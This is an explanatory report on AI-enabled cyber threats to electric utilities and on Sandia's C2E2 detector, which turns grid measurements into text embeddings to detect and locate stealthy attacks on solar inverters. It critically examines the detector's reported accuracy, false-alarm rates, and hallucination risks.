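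Utilities are badly placed to keep up. The Swiss NCSC now recommends installing critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, but a utility can hardly do that for a controller that engineers can stop only during planned maintenance. The strongest cyber abilities are also likely to spread. Peter Haigh, the UK NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. AISI points out that once such a model is released, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw it. Haigh also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already break into some British company networks on their own.

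Dragos makes the best case that AI has brought a smaller change. Its investigations have not found attackers using AI agents to disrupt infrastructure on their own, and it found that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to control systems. Its view carries some weight because it sells monitoring for control networks and could profit from alarm. Richard Horne, who heads the UK NCSC, similarly said that AI has not invented new ways to attack but lets attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at much greater scale and speed, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. On this view, utilities mainly need to fix problems they have known about for years. Horne's agency still expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years.

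Both sides agree that AI reduces the time and skill an attack requires. They disagree about how much attackers' lack of skill was protecting the grid. States with experienced teams could attack a utility before AI, and may have been held back more by restraint than by lack of ability. Lack of skill is a greater obstacle for a criminal group with no engineers, and in the Mexican case such an attacker reached the edge of a control network without entering it.

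Dragos also based its view on an intrusion that ended in February, before Mythos Preview and the Astra models. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach its "Critical" threshold, which covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The December results make it hard to assume that AI still has the limits it had in early 2026. The evidence supports expecting more intruders on utilities' office networks, and sooner. There is much less evidence on whether AI can enable them to cause a large outage from there.

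### What Secure From AI has produced

According to MeriTalk, CESER director McClure said in September that energy tops adversaries' list of targets and that AI is one of the office's top three priorities. The Department of Energy promises evaluations, stress tests and countermeasures under Secure From AI, but its program page lists no published results for them yet.

The Siemens advisory, a joint warning from the Department and four other agencies, is the nearest thing to a published countermeasure. The agencies advise operators to take controllers off the internet, install updates, restrict who can change settings, and watch for unusual commands, but they do not mention AI-FORTS. Detection tools from the Secure With AI pillar, such as C2E2, could also help against AI-enabled attacks. Sandia's STAISYS includes threat models, but it is mainly a testing project.

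The published evaluations come from elsewhere, mainly from AISI and Booz Allen. Neither has tested models against a working utility's mix of feeders, relays and inverters while operators defend it, and AISI is only now adding active defenses to its cyber ranges. The national laboratories have the grid equipment and expertise to run such a test, which would address the least understood part of the threat.

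## How C2E2 detects and locates an attack

The C2E2 team first tried conventional models, which missed small anomalies within the normal range. Fragkos told Sandia Lab News that he spent two months preparing data that would make these anomalies visible. Collecting, cleaning and organizing raw readings took about 90 percent of the time needed to build a detector.

Conventional models also typically lack information about the network's topology. They take in a row of numbers, one for each measurement, which doesn't show which devices share a wire. Engineers can add that information by hand, for instance by adding a column for the voltage difference between each pair of neighboring devices. But they have to know the network well to choose useful columns, and they may have to start again when the utility adds equipment or reroutes power. Fragkos wanted a language model to do this instead.

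### Origin and status

Fragkos, Wright and Birk Jones make up the team behind C2E2, which CESER has funded since 2024. Jones also worked on an earlier Sandia design that, like C2E2, combined data from computer networks with physical measurements. Chavez, Lai and colleagues proposed that design for solar panels and other small energy sources in *Hybrid Intrusion Detection System Design for Distributed Energy Resource Systems*.

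The three researchers call their method GraphLLM-CPS, where CPS stands for cyber-physical systems. They presented it at a workshop in Tempe, Arizona, in October 2025, and their paper won the best paper award in the workshop's industry session. The engineering association IEEE (2025) published the paper in the proceedings.

C2E2's place in AI-FORTS is a little unclear. The Department of Energy counts it as part of the program, but Sandia National Laboratories' August list of funded projects includes C2E2's successor, GANDALF, instead. That would make sense if C2E2 predates the combined program and GANDALF continues its work with new funding.

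GANDALF may also change the method. Its goals include finding out how well generative AI detects anomalies in tabular data, and a table does not by itself record how equipment is connected. The rest of this section describes GraphLLM-CPS, the version the team has published.

### Volt-var control, with numbers

The team tested its method on an attack against inverters' volt-var control. Interconnection standards require solar and storage equipment to include a range of such grid-support functions. The patent document *Systems and methods for detecting and mitigating cyber attacks on power systems* warns that each function poses a different type and level of risk if an adversary controls it.

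An inverter performs volt-var control by following a curve that assigns an amount of reactive power to each voltage. Engineers usually write voltages as a fraction of the nominal value, so on a 120-volt outlet 1.05 means 126 volts. IEEE 1547-2018, the US standard for connecting such equipment, has a default curve for inverters on feeders with a lot of solar power. Between 0.98 and 1.02, the inverter neither absorbs nor supplies reactive power. Above 1.02, it absorbs an amount that rises linearly to 44 percent of its rating at 1.08. Below 0.98, it supplies reactive power in the same way, reaching 44 percent at 0.92.

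Suppose 100 houses near the end of a feeder each have an inverter rated at 10 kilovolt-amperes, and the voltage there is 1.05 on a sunny day. That is halfway between 1.02 and 1.08, so each inverter absorbs half of 44 percent, or 22 percent, of its rating. This comes to 2.2 kilovars (a unit of reactive power) per house, or 220 kilovars in total.

As a fraction of nominal voltage, the voltage change is roughly the reactive power times the line's reactance (its opposition to changes in current), divided by the square of the line voltage. On a 4,160-volt feeder, a mile or so of overhead line between the substation and the houses could plausibly have a reactance of 0.8 ohms. The change is then 220,000 times 0.8, divided by 4,160 squared, or about 0.01, so the inverters would be holding the voltage down by about 1 percent.

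If an intruder switches off volt-var control in all 100 inverters, the voltage rises from 1.05 to about 1.06, or from 126 to 127 volts. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) gives 0.95 to 1.05 as a typical permitted band, so an ordinary voltage alarm would detect the rise.

On a milder day, the same attack is much harder to see. At a voltage of 1.03, the curve requires each inverter to absorb only about 0.7 kilovars. Without that response, the voltage rises by about a third of a percent, to 1.033, which is well inside the band. Zero reactive power is also a normal reading for every inverter on this curve when the voltage is close to nominal. Only the combination of the two readings is abnormal, because an inverter at 1.033 should be absorbing some reactive power.

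A simple program could catch this case without AI by comparing each inverter's output with its curve. But it would need every inverter's current settings, which utilities and owners may change for legitimate reasons, and readings that have not been falsified. *DynaTrust-VVC* (2026), a study of another detector for volt-var control, includes an attack that lowers voltage readings by 0.035. If the true voltage is 1.04, the inverter reads 1.005 and, on the default curve, absorbs no reactive power when it should absorb about 15 percent of its rating. The reported voltage and reactive power still fit the curve, so only readings from elsewhere on the feeder can expose the attack.

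### The test feeder

Sandia ran its experiment on a simulated network, the IEEE 123-bus feeder, which power engineers use as a standard test case. A bus is a point where lines or equipment meet. The feeder operates at 4,160 volts and is radial, meaning its lines branch outward from one source without forming loops.

The feeder is a demanding test for a detector because its voltages vary for many reasons other than attacks. Its three phases (the circuits that together carry the power) have unequal loads, so two houses on the same street can have different voltages. Voltage regulators also change the voltage along the feeder, as do capacitors, which supply reactive power. A detector that treated every jump in voltage as an attack would raise a false alarm whenever a regulator made an adjustment.

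The team added a hypothetical set of 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles to this feeder, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Using words to look for glitches*. The team then simulated a stealthy attack on the solar inverters' volt-var curves. The detector had to recognize that something was wrong and identify the node where it was happening.

In a simulation, researchers know which inverter they attacked and when, so they can label every example correctly. Nobody could run the same experiment on a feeder that serves real customers, and recorded attacks are scarce. Sweeten, Elshazly and colleagues (2025) note in *Cyber-Physical Fusion for GNN-Based Attack Detection in Smart Power Grids* that utilities and governments rarely release any operating data, so researchers commonly rely on the IEEE test systems.

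Simulated measurements, however, are cleaner and more complete than a utility's. In a simulation, a researcher can read the voltage at all 123 buses in every time step, while many real feeders have few sensors beyond the substation. On real networks, meters also fail, clocks drift and network maps contain mistakes. A detector trained on simulated measurements can learn to depend on clean, complete data that a utility doesn't have.

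### Turning the grid into text

GraphLLM-CPS first represents the system as a graph, which is a set of nodes and the links between them. A node can be a bus, an inverter or a vehicle charger. A link can be a power line or, because C2E2 also covers computer systems, a communication connection.

Much of this step can be automated, because the files that describe a simulated feeder already list its parts and connections. *PowerGraph-LLM* (2025), a system that uses language models to plan how power plants should share the load, starts from such files. It sorts their contents into buses, loads, generators, lines and the connection to the outside grid, then writes the result as tables or graph descriptions for the language model. For a real feeder, the same information would have to come from the utility's maps and equipment lists.

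Next, a program writes a text for each node, which can cover the computer systems as well as the electrical equipment. The following example is invented for illustration and does not come from Sandia's data:

> Node 37 is a rooftop solar inverter rated at 10 kilovolt-amperes and connected to nodes 36 and 38. Its voltage is 1.03 times nominal, and its output is 7.0 kilowatts and 0.0 kilovars of reactive power. Volt-var control is on. A command from a new network address last changed the settings 14 minutes ago.

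Suppose node 36 has the same kind of inverter at the same voltage, but it absorbs 0.7 kilovars and nobody has changed its settings in months. Its text would differ from node 37's only in one number and one sentence about the settings.

Writing the data as text makes it easy to combine different kinds of information. In a table of numbers, an engineer would have to decide how to encode "a new network address" and how to combine it with a voltage. A missing reading would also need a replacement value, which the model may treat as a real measurement. In text, the program can write that the reading is unavailable.

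### From text to a verdict

A language model then turns each text into an embedding, the list of numbers described earlier. The model has learned from its training text that an inverter is related to solar panels and that a settings change is a kind of event, so the engineers don't have to supply this knowledge. The technique also applies outside power grids. In *Applying Text Embedding Models for Efficient Analysis in Labeled Property Graphs*, Podstawski (2025) uses ready-made models to embed the text attached to a graph's nodes and links, then uses the embeddings to classify the nodes without changing the graph.

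The detector uses classifiers to pick out the few differences between embeddings that matter and ignore the rest. Classifiers are small machine-learning models that learn from labeled examples to sort items into categories. Measuring only how far an embedding is from normal ones would be a poor test. The texts for nodes 36 and 37 share most of their words, so their embeddings would probably be close together, while the embedding for a healthy electric vehicle charger would be far from both.

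In a toy example, each embedding has only three numbers. Node 37's is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and node 36's is (0.3, 0.1, 0.5). From its training examples, a classifier has learned to multiply the three numbers by −1, 5 and 0, add up the results and subtract 2.5. This gives node 37 a score of 1.8 and node 36 a score of −2.3. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns these scores into probabilities of about 86 percent and 9 percent. The probabilities differ so much because the nodes have very different second numbers, which the classifier weights most heavily, although their other two numbers are almost the same.

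The program does this for every node on the feeder. If no node has a high probability, it reports normal operation. If node 37 has a high probability, the program has detected and located an anomaly in a single step.

This calculation uses logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, as an example. Sandia National Laboratories fed its embeddings into "two different classifiers" but did not identify them in its article. One may detect the anomaly while the other locates it, or the team may have tried two kinds of classifier on both tasks. Sandia described the models as low-cost and reported that they were very successful at both tasks.

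Sandia's accounts of the project differ slightly on what the language model does. In Sandia Lab News, the language model automates the data engineering and passes a "clean dataset" to a machine-learning model, which detects and locates threats. In GraphLLM-CPS, the embeddings seem to be that dataset. An embedding model doesn't generate text, so it cannot hallucinate in the usual sense, but it can represent a text badly.

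### Where the method could fail

Numbers are the most obvious weak point. Language models process text in fragments, and "1.03" and "1.05" are very similar strings. But an inverter on the default curve should respond to 1.05 with three times as much reactive power as to 1.03. No classifier can recover this difference if the embedding doesn't preserve it.

The wording of the texts can help. A program could write that the voltage is high for the time of day, or that the reactive power is 0.7 kilovars below what the curve requires. But then an engineer has to decide which comparisons to include, which brings back some of the manual work that C2E2 is supposed to remove.

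Whether a classifier can detect the falsified voltage sensor depends on how much each text contains about the neighboring nodes. If node 37's text only names nodes 36 and 38, it is consistent with normal operation. If it also includes their voltages of 1.04, node 37's reading of 1.005 stands out. However, adding neighbors makes every text longer, and a large attack can falsify their readings too. *DynaTrust-VVC* includes a case with false readings at three buses at once.

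The classifiers also need examples of attacks. Sandia hopes the language model's general knowledge will reduce the number needed. But a classifier trained only on attacks on volt-var curves can't be expected to recognize a charger that switches on and off at the wrong times. The team would have to simulate that attack too, or train a detector on normal data alone and accept more false alarms.

Running the language model also takes computing power. At one update a minute, it has to process about 177,000 texts a day for 123 nodes. At one update every five seconds, it has to process more than two million. Computing an embedding takes much less computing power than generating an answer, and a program can skip nodes where nothing has changed. But a utility may have hundreds of feeders, many with more nodes than this one.

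Sandia's public articles do not name the language model C2E2 uses. A small model can run on a utility's own computers, while a large commercial model may produce better embeddings but usually runs in the cloud. To use a cloud model, the utility would have to continuously send an outside company a description of its network, which is information an attacker would want.

### Other ways to find the node

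Researchers have tried several other designs for the same problem. The table compares the main ones with GraphLLM-CPS.

| Design | What it takes in | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings with classifiers (GraphLLM-CPS) | A text about each node | Running a language model for every node | Small numerical differences |
| Graph neural network | Numbers for each node, plus the links | Collecting enough suitable training data | Attacks unlike those in the training data |
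| Language model asked for a verdict | Readings and rules written as text | Running a larger model that writes answers | Deviations hidden in raw numbers |
| Physical model of the feeder | Readings and the lines' electrical properties | Building and updating the model | Attacks smaller than the model's own errors |

A graph neural network is the closest alternative, because it uses topology directly. Each node starts with its own numbers, such as voltage and power. The first layer combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbors, using weights learned in training. After a second layer, each node's numbers also reflect conditions two links away. The model therefore combines a false voltage reading with the neighbors' true readings, and no program has to describe those readings in text.

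Sweeten and colleagues built such detectors for two small test systems with 14 and 30 buses. They connected a real-time grid simulator to an emulated computer network, applied a six-month load pattern, and recorded both physical measurements and network traffic during normal operation and several kinds of attack. Using both kinds of data instead of one raised the detection rate by up to 16 percent. The graph networks outperformed other detectors by up to 26 percent.

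In another test, detection fell by only 1 to 2 percent when just the generators and the most critical 35 percent of nodes were monitored. This is encouraging for graph networks, since utilities almost never have complete measurements. But the study mainly measured detection, and missing sensors should hurt localization more, because a detector can often pick up a disturbance from a few buses away without identifying which unmonitored device caused it.

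Fragkos told Sandia Lab News that traditional AI is "not great" with the topology and physics of the grid. That is a fair criticism of models whose input is a plain list of numbers, but graph networks are designed to handle topology. The argument for C2E2 over a graph network must therefore depend on how much labor and training data each needs.

*Domain-Prior-Regularized Graph Modeling for Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that graph-based models often struggle in small systems with few labeled anomalies and limited normal data. They pick up coincidental correlations and infer unstable connections between sensors. The paper proposes building knowledge of the system's design into the graph with a language model's help. This is some evidence in C2E2's favor, because the problem is worst when the model has to infer the connections itself, and a utility with a good map of its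 feeder can supply them.

Graph networks can also do well on small systems. *A Graph-Net with Node Embeddings to Detect False Data Injection Attacks*, published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports up to 98.95 percent accuracy in detecting false data on a small microgrid with solar panels, storage and a load. Finding the source of false data is much easier with so few components than on a feeder with 123 buses. A convincing comparison would require testing both designs on the same feeder with the same attacks. In its public articles, Sandia compares C2E2 only with the team's earlier process.

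### Asking a language model directly

A simpler approach is to give a language model the readings and ask whether they look normal. Liu, Wu and Liu (2025) tried this in *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Smart Grids*, using a transmission network with 118 buses. Each example contained 255 readings, and they created anomalies by changing three randomly chosen readings by 15 percent. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, to apply a common statistical rule that treats a reading as suspicious if it is at least three standard deviations from its average.

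The model was right 36.2 percent of the time when it had the rule and the raw values but not the averages and standard deviations needed to apply the rule. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50 percent, because half of the test examples were anomalies. Adding the averages and standard deviations raised accuracy to 56.8 percent. Accuracy reached 71.8 percent when the researchers calculated each reading's distance from its average, in standard deviations, and gave the model only those distances.

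Even then, the model's accuracy and detection rate imply that it raised false alarms on roughly 56 percent of the normal examples, though it caught nearly every anomaly. A few lines of code that applied the rule directly scored 88.8 percent, while the language model reached 84 percent after extra training.

GPT-OSS-20B dates from 2025, and today's leading models would probably do much better, partly because they can write and run the code themselves. But if the answer comes from the code, a utility can run the code without a model at almost no cost. The experiment also used large deviations, which a statistical rule detects well. The rule would miss an attack that keeps each reading within its normal range, no matter how well a model applied the rule.

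The only version that beat the code was a hybrid in which the language model selected the most relevant measurements and a conventional neural network made the decision. It was right 94 percent of the time and raised no false alarms, though it missed 12 percent of the anomalies. C2E2 similarly uses a language model to prepare the data and a smaller model to decide. Liu and colleagues worked with a different network and different anomalies, so their result supports this division of work more than it supports C2E2 itself.

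One advantage of a model that writes answers is that it can name the measurements that led to its verdict, which gives the operator both a location and a reason to check. A classifier that uses an embedding can identify node 37 but cannot easily show why, because the numbers in an embedding have no plain meaning.

Researchers can also train a small language model to identify attacks itself. In *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays*, Saber, Jafari and colleagues (2026) converted current measurements from transformer protection relays into text and trained compact models to tell attacks from real faults. One of them, DistilBERT, detected up to 97.62 percent of attacks and recognized every real fault. Such models are small enough to run in a substation. However, each one monitors a single known transformer, so it does not have to search a network for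 the source of an attack.

Another option is to examine commands instead of measurements. *Large Language Model for Smart Inverter Cyber-Attack Detection* (Selim, 2026) describes using a language model to check the text of volt-var commands for manipulated curves, and reports a test with a real feeder in Colorado. In principle, this could stop a bad setting before it affects the voltage, and the command's destination gives the location of the attack. But the method cannot detect an intruder who changes the inverter without sending a command through the monitored channel, or one who falsifies the voltage sensor and leaves the curve alone.

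### Using the physics of the feeder

A detector can also calculate what each voltage should be. *DynaTrust-VVC* uses the same 123-bus feeder as Sandia, with ten solar inverters and a reading every minute. It uses a model of the feeder to calculate how much a change in power at one point should affect the voltage at another. It compares each inverter with the three neighbors that influence it most and lowers the trust it assigns to an inverter whose readings do not fit.

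The approach also includes a small neural network, with 135 adjustable numbers compared with about 21 billion in GPT-OSS-20B. The network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings and reconstructs abnormal ones poorly. Sandia has also built an autoencoder for the grid. *DynaTrust-VVC* also tests the detector on a harmless event, a sudden drop in solar output, to check that it does not mistake bad weather for an attack.

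*A distributed voltage inference framework for cyber-physical attacks detection and localization* describes a method for locating attacks without a language model. The method divides the feeder into sections, predicts voltages, corrects the predictions and identifies the sources of compromised measurements. Its developers tested it on 13-node and 123-node feeders and with physical hardware connected to the simulation.

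These methods treat a voltage as a quantity, so they can distinguish 1.03 from 1.05, and an engineer can check how they reach a result. But they need an accurate description of the lines and equipment, which many utilities lack for their local feeders. They also can't easily use a clue like a command from a new network address. A utility could combine a physical model with a language model. The physical model would calculate how far each reading is from its expected value, and the text for each node could include the result, so the language model wouldn't have to do the arithmetic.

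## What C2E2's reported results show

The C2E2 team spent about two months on its first detector, which reached a "threat detection accuracy" of 85 percent, according to Sandia Lab News. Data engineering took about 90 percent of that time. In the new process, a language model does the data engineering, training takes a couple of hours, and accuracy is 95 percent.

On the same test data, that would mean 5 errors in every 100 cases instead of 15. But Sandia's public articles do not describe the data behind either figure, so part of the improvement could come from an easier test.

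The time saved is also uncertain. The two months cover an engineer's whole first attempt at a new problem, while the couple of hours cover only training, after the team had designed the new process. Timing both methods on a second feeder would be fairer, because some of the original engineering would carry over. The saving could still matter a great deal to a utility. Preparing detectors for 300 feeders would take one engineer 50 years at two months each, while one computer could train them all in 25 days at two hours each.

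### What the 95 percent measures

Sandia and the Department of Energy describe the 95 percent accuracy figure differently. In Sandia Lab News, it applies to a process that reports both whether there is a threat and where it is, but it is unclear whether an answer must get both right to count as correct. The earlier 85 percent is for detection alone. The Department lists "Detecting and locating the source of cyber threats with 95% accuracy" among C2E2's benefits. It refers readers to Sandia for details and mentions no test of its own, so it was probably restating Sandia's figure in stronger terms.

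Sandia Lab News published the 95 percent figure months after the team presented its IEEE paper and did not link it to the paper's experiment. The figure may come from the test on the 123-bus feeder or from later work. Sandia National Laboratories' summary of the paper doesn't settle which, because it gives no percentages, only the words "very successful".

The difference in wording matters because locating an attack by luck is much harder than detecting one. A coin toss would detect half the attacks and be right half the time overall. Picking one of the feeder's 45 solar systems at random would find a single compromised one about 2 percent of the time. Locating 95 percent of attacks would therefore be more impressive than only detecting 95 percent. If C2E2 detected 95 percent of attacks and then found the right node for 95 percent of those, it would both detect and locate only about 90 percent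 of attacks.

### Accuracy and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly. When nearly all cases are normal, a detector can score very well without detecting any attacks. Suppose an attacker has altered one node on a 123-node feeder. A program that calls every node normal classifies 122 of them correctly, so it is 99.2 percent accurate even though it missed the attack. A detector that classifies each node correctly 95 percent of the time scores lower but would probably find the altered node. It would also wrongly flag about six healthy nodes at every reading.

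Three other measures separate these errors:

- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector catches: true alarms divided by all attacks.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real: true alarms divided by all alarms.
- **The false alarm rate** is the share of normal periods in which the detector raises an alarm: false alarms divided by all normal periods.

Precision depends on how common attacks are. As another example, suppose a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both attacks and normal periods, and one period in 10,000 contains an attack. Over 10,000 periods, the detector would raise an average of 0.95 true alarms and about 500 false ones (5 percent of the 9,999 normal periods). That is about 526 false alarms for each true one, or a precision of about 0.2 percent.

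With one reading a minute, the operator would get 72 false alarms a day from a single feeder. The assumed attack rate of one minute in 10,000 is high, since it amounts to an hour-long attack every 14 months. If attacks are rarer, the ratio of false alarms to real ones is higher.

Very different detectors can also have the same 95 percent accuracy. The three in this table are invented, and each would reach that accuracy on a test with equal numbers of attacks and normal periods.

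| Recall | False alarm rate | False alarms per true alarm, with attacks in 1 of 10,000 periods |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0% | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 526 |
| 100% | 10% | 1,000 |

A utility might use the first detector but would soon switch off the other two. Sandia's and the Department's public articles give no recall, precision or false alarm rate for C2E2, so the 95 percent figure could apply to any of the three detectors.

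A utility can reduce false alarms by waiting for three abnormal readings in a row. If the errors in the 95 percent example were independent, this would leave about 1.5 false alarms for each true one, and the detector would still catch 86 percent of attacks that lasted at least three readings. But errors on a feeder are rarely independent. A broken meter gives odd readings for hours, and a detector that misclassifies the first will probably misclassify the next two.

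Good localization would also help, because an operator who is pointed to one inverter can check it fairly quickly and can tolerate more false alarms than one who has to search a whole feeder each time.

### What a simulated attack can establish

A simulation can show that the data contains the information needed to find an attack and that the method can extract it. This result is meaningful for C2E2 because the team chose a stealthy attack of the kind its earlier models had missed. How well the result applies to other attacks depends on how the team separated its training examples from its test examples, which Sandia's articles do not describe.

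If most of the simulated attacks hit the same few inverters and each node's text includes its name, a classifier could learn that node 37, for example, is often under attack and score well without using the readings. Assigning individual minutes to training and testing at random can cause a similar problem. A feeder's readings at 12:01 are nearly the same as at 12:00, so the test would contain near copies of the training examples. A stricter test would use inverters and days that were not in the training data.

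Testing the detector on a known type of attack also doesn't show how it would handle a new one. The simulated feeder already includes 19 electric vehicles, so the team could train the detector on attacks on inverters and test it on attacks on chargers. A real attacker may also adapt, for example by changing the inverters' settings a little at a time and stopping before the detector reacts.

The false alarm rate is the hardest figure to get from a simulation because it depends on which harmless events the researchers thought to include. For example, a manufacturer's routine software update might change the volt-var settings of hundreds of inverters overnight. A detector trained on data in which such changes occurred only during attacks would probably raise hundreds of alarms.

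A small test also leaves a detector's performance uncertain. If a detector catches 95 of 100 simulated attacks, its true recall could plausibly be between 89 and 98 percent. Showing that false alarms are very rare takes far more data. To be reasonably confident that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 periods, researchers would need about 30,000 normal periods with no false alarms. At one reading a minute, that would take about three weeks, and a three-week test in spring would not cover a winter storm or a summer heat wave.

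A utility could collect this evidence without an attack by running the detector on a working feeder and counting the alarms. Fragkos wants to test C2E2 with a utility once the team understands hallucinations better.

### What near real time would require

The Department says C2E2 tells operators where a threat is occurring in "near real-time", but does not define the term. Sandia reports that training the detector takes a couple of hours. Once trained, a detector can work much faster than that.

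The total delay includes the wait for the next reading, the time to send and process it, and the wait for any further readings the detector needs before it raises an alarm. If a utility collects readings once a minute and waits for three abnormal ones in a row, the operator learns of an attack two to three minutes after it starts, even if processing is instantaneous.

Faster readings leave less time for the language model. With one update every five seconds, a computer that processes the 123 nodes one after another has about 40 milliseconds for each text. An earlier Sandia detector takes in 60 grid measurements a second, according to R&D World. At that rate, C2E2 would have to write and embed 7,380 texts a second to give every node a new text for each measurement. To keep up, it would have to summarize many measurements in each text or run the language model less often.

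How much delay is acceptable depends on the attack. If an intruder switches off volt-var control on a mild day, the voltage stays within its limits, and a delay of a few minutes may do no harm. An intruder who opens breakers, as in Ukraine, can cut off thousands of customers in that time. C2E2 passes its findings to people, who also need time to react, so it cannot replace protective relays that trip automatically within a fraction of a second.

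Changes to the grid raise another timing problem. A utility can move a street from one feeder to another in seconds by operating a few switches. If the detector then needs a couple of hours of new training, it will rely on an outdated map until training finishes. The team could avoid this if a trained detector still worked after a program updated the connections in the texts, but Sandia has not reported testing that.

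### How other language-model detectors performed

C2E2's 95 percent is in the same range as other recent results for language models on grid data, but the tests differ greatly.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a 14-bus transmission network, with 68 readings per example. They used the same language model, statistical rule and kind of anomaly as in the 118-bus study, which three of the four researchers also wrote.

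Sadeghi Gougheri and Sun, in *Zero-Shot Power System Anomaly Detection and Mitigation Using Large Language Models*, instead had the commercial model GPT-4.1 mini forecast each signal's next value from the previous 20, without training it on grid data. Ordinary code then compared the forecasts with the actual readings. They tested this on a 13-node feeder simulated in real time with hardware connected, which they attacked by falsifying power readings.

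*Intelligent Detection and Early Warning of Power System Cybersecurity Threats*, by Li, Lin and Li, describes a system from China's State Grid Corporation that combines control-system logs, electrical measurements, network traffic and topology. *Causal Reasoning System for Power Grid Security Alerts* pairs a language model with a graph neural network. The table also includes the relay study by Saber and colleagues. F1, one of the measures, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum.

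| Study | Test system | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2E2 | Published experiment: simulated 123-bus feeder | Accuracy, possibly including location | 95% |
| Liu and colleagues, smaller network | Simulated 14-bus network | F1 of the hybrid detector | 97.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, larger network | Simulated 118-bus network | Accuracy of the hybrid detector | 94.0% |
| Sadeghi Gougheri and Sun | 13-node feeder with hardware | Recall for one signal | 88.2% |
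| Saber and colleagues | Transformer protection relays | Recall | Up to 97.62% |
| Li and colleagues | 2 million samples of mixed data | Accuracy | 95.4% |
| *Causal Reasoning System for Power Grid Security Alerts* | Grids of up to 2,000 buses | F1 | 95.6% |

Ranking these scores would be a mistake, because a single score doesn't show which kinds of errors a model makes. In Liu and colleagues' two studies, those errors differed between networks even though the model and the rule stayed the same. When the model was given only how far each reading was from its average, it was 78.5 percent accurate on the smaller network and 71.8 percent on the larger one. On the smaller network, it missed more than a third of the anomalies but rarely raised a false alarm. On the larger one, it caught almost every anomaly but raised an alarm on more than half of the normal examples.

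The hybrid detectors did best on both networks. On the smaller network, 80.3 percent of the neural network's alarms were real when it was used alone, compared with 98 percent when the language model selected the readings. But half of the test examples were anomalies. If attacks occurred in one period in 10,000, the hybrid's false alarm rate of about 2 percent would mean roughly 200 false alarms for each real one.

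The hybrid for the larger network raised no false alarms in a test with about 100 normal examples. A detector with an actual false alarm rate of 3 percent would also raise none in about one such test in 20. At one reading a minute, that rate would produce about 43 false alarms a day.

Sadeghi Gougheri and Sun's detector flagged 45 of the 51 time points when the signal was under attack. It caught every attack, with an average delay of 170 seconds. A conventional neural network flagged 34 points, and ChatGPT, given the raw data and no supporting code, flagged 10. Their average delays were 450 and 1,200 seconds. These comparisons are useful, but they don't account for false alarms, so a detector that raised an alarm at every moment would flag all 51 points with no delay.

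The two researchers did not report accuracy or precision because they had labeled only the attacks. Their detector is also meant to find other anomalies, such as a sudden jump in demand, and these detections would have been counted as errors. The choice was reasonable for the experiment, but it leaves the false alarm rate unreported. Most of the events the detector found were normal or minor changes in demand, which a second stage then sorted by severity.

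Li and colleagues report the accuracy closest to C2E2's, 95.4 percent, along with a recall of 96.3 percent and a false alarm rate of 2.7 percent. If the detector only had to tell attacks from normal cases, its accuracy would lie between the recall and the 97.3 percent of normal cases it gets right. The reported accuracy is lower than both, so it probably measures a harder task, such as sorting threats into types. The reported delay of 13.2 milliseconds is presumably the computing time for one sample, so it can't be compared with the 170 seconds above, which is the time from the start of an attack to its detection.

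C2E2's main purpose was to find the right node, but none of the other scores in the table measures how often a detector does this. To compare the designs properly, researchers would have to run them on the same feeder, with the same attacks and harmless events, and count wrong locations as errors.

### How a hallucination could hide or invent an attack

Fragkos said in Sandia Lab News that avoiding hallucinations in the language model's data is "still a big question mark." The risk is greater if a language model writes the cleaned data itself, as his description suggests, or explains an alarm to an operator, than if it only produces embeddings, which cannot contain invented text.

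Suppose an intruder has switched off volt-var control at node 37. The voltage is slightly high, and the inverter absorbs no reactive power when it should absorb 0.7 kilovars. A language model that prepares this record might write 0.7 instead of 0.0, because 0.7 usually goes with that voltage. The record would then look normal, and the classifier could not detect the attack.

The opposite error, a false alarm, is also possible. If a meter at node 52 fails to report its reactive power and the model fills the gap with 0.0, the classifier could mistake a healthy inverter for one that has stopped responding and report an attack. If the model instead gets a connection wrong, the detector may detect a real attack but send the operator to the wrong street.

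Language models learn to produce likely text, and in grid data the likely value is usually the normal one. Errors in data preparation may therefore hide an attack more often than they produce false signs of one. This is a guess, and the balance could differ between models.

In Liu and colleagues' results for their larger network, the model often invented alarms. When it received only the readings' distances from their averages, it just had to check whether any distance was 3 or more. The rule itself gave a false alarm on 22 percent of normal examples, because some normal readings do go that far. The model raised an alarm on about 56 percent, so in at least a third of the normal examples it reported an anomaly although no reading had reached the limit. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but on a feeder that is read every minute, even a 1 percent rate would produce about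 14 unjustified alarms a day.

### GANDALF and the next steps

In GANDALF, the AI-FORTS project that builds on C2E2, Sandia National Laboratories plans to measure this problem by evaluating how accurately and quickly generative AI finds anomalies in tables of grid data, and by developing methods to quantify hallucinations. The system is also meant to explain its findings in text, which gives it more opportunities to hallucinate than a detector that only outputs a node number.

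Sandia's announcement does not describe how the team will do the measuring. Measuring errors in data preparation could be fairly simple, because the original readings are available. A program can compare the language model's output with those readings and count the numbers that the model changed, added or left out. With five numbers a minute for each of 123 nodes, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce almost 900 wrong numbers a day. The team could then insert simulated attacks and count how many the detector misses because of such errors.

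Explanations are harder to check. A program can confirm that a reading mentioned in an explanation exists and has the stated value, but showing that the reading caused the alarm is more difficult. To test this, researchers could change the reading to a normal value and run the detector again. If the alarm remains, the explanation was at best incomplete.

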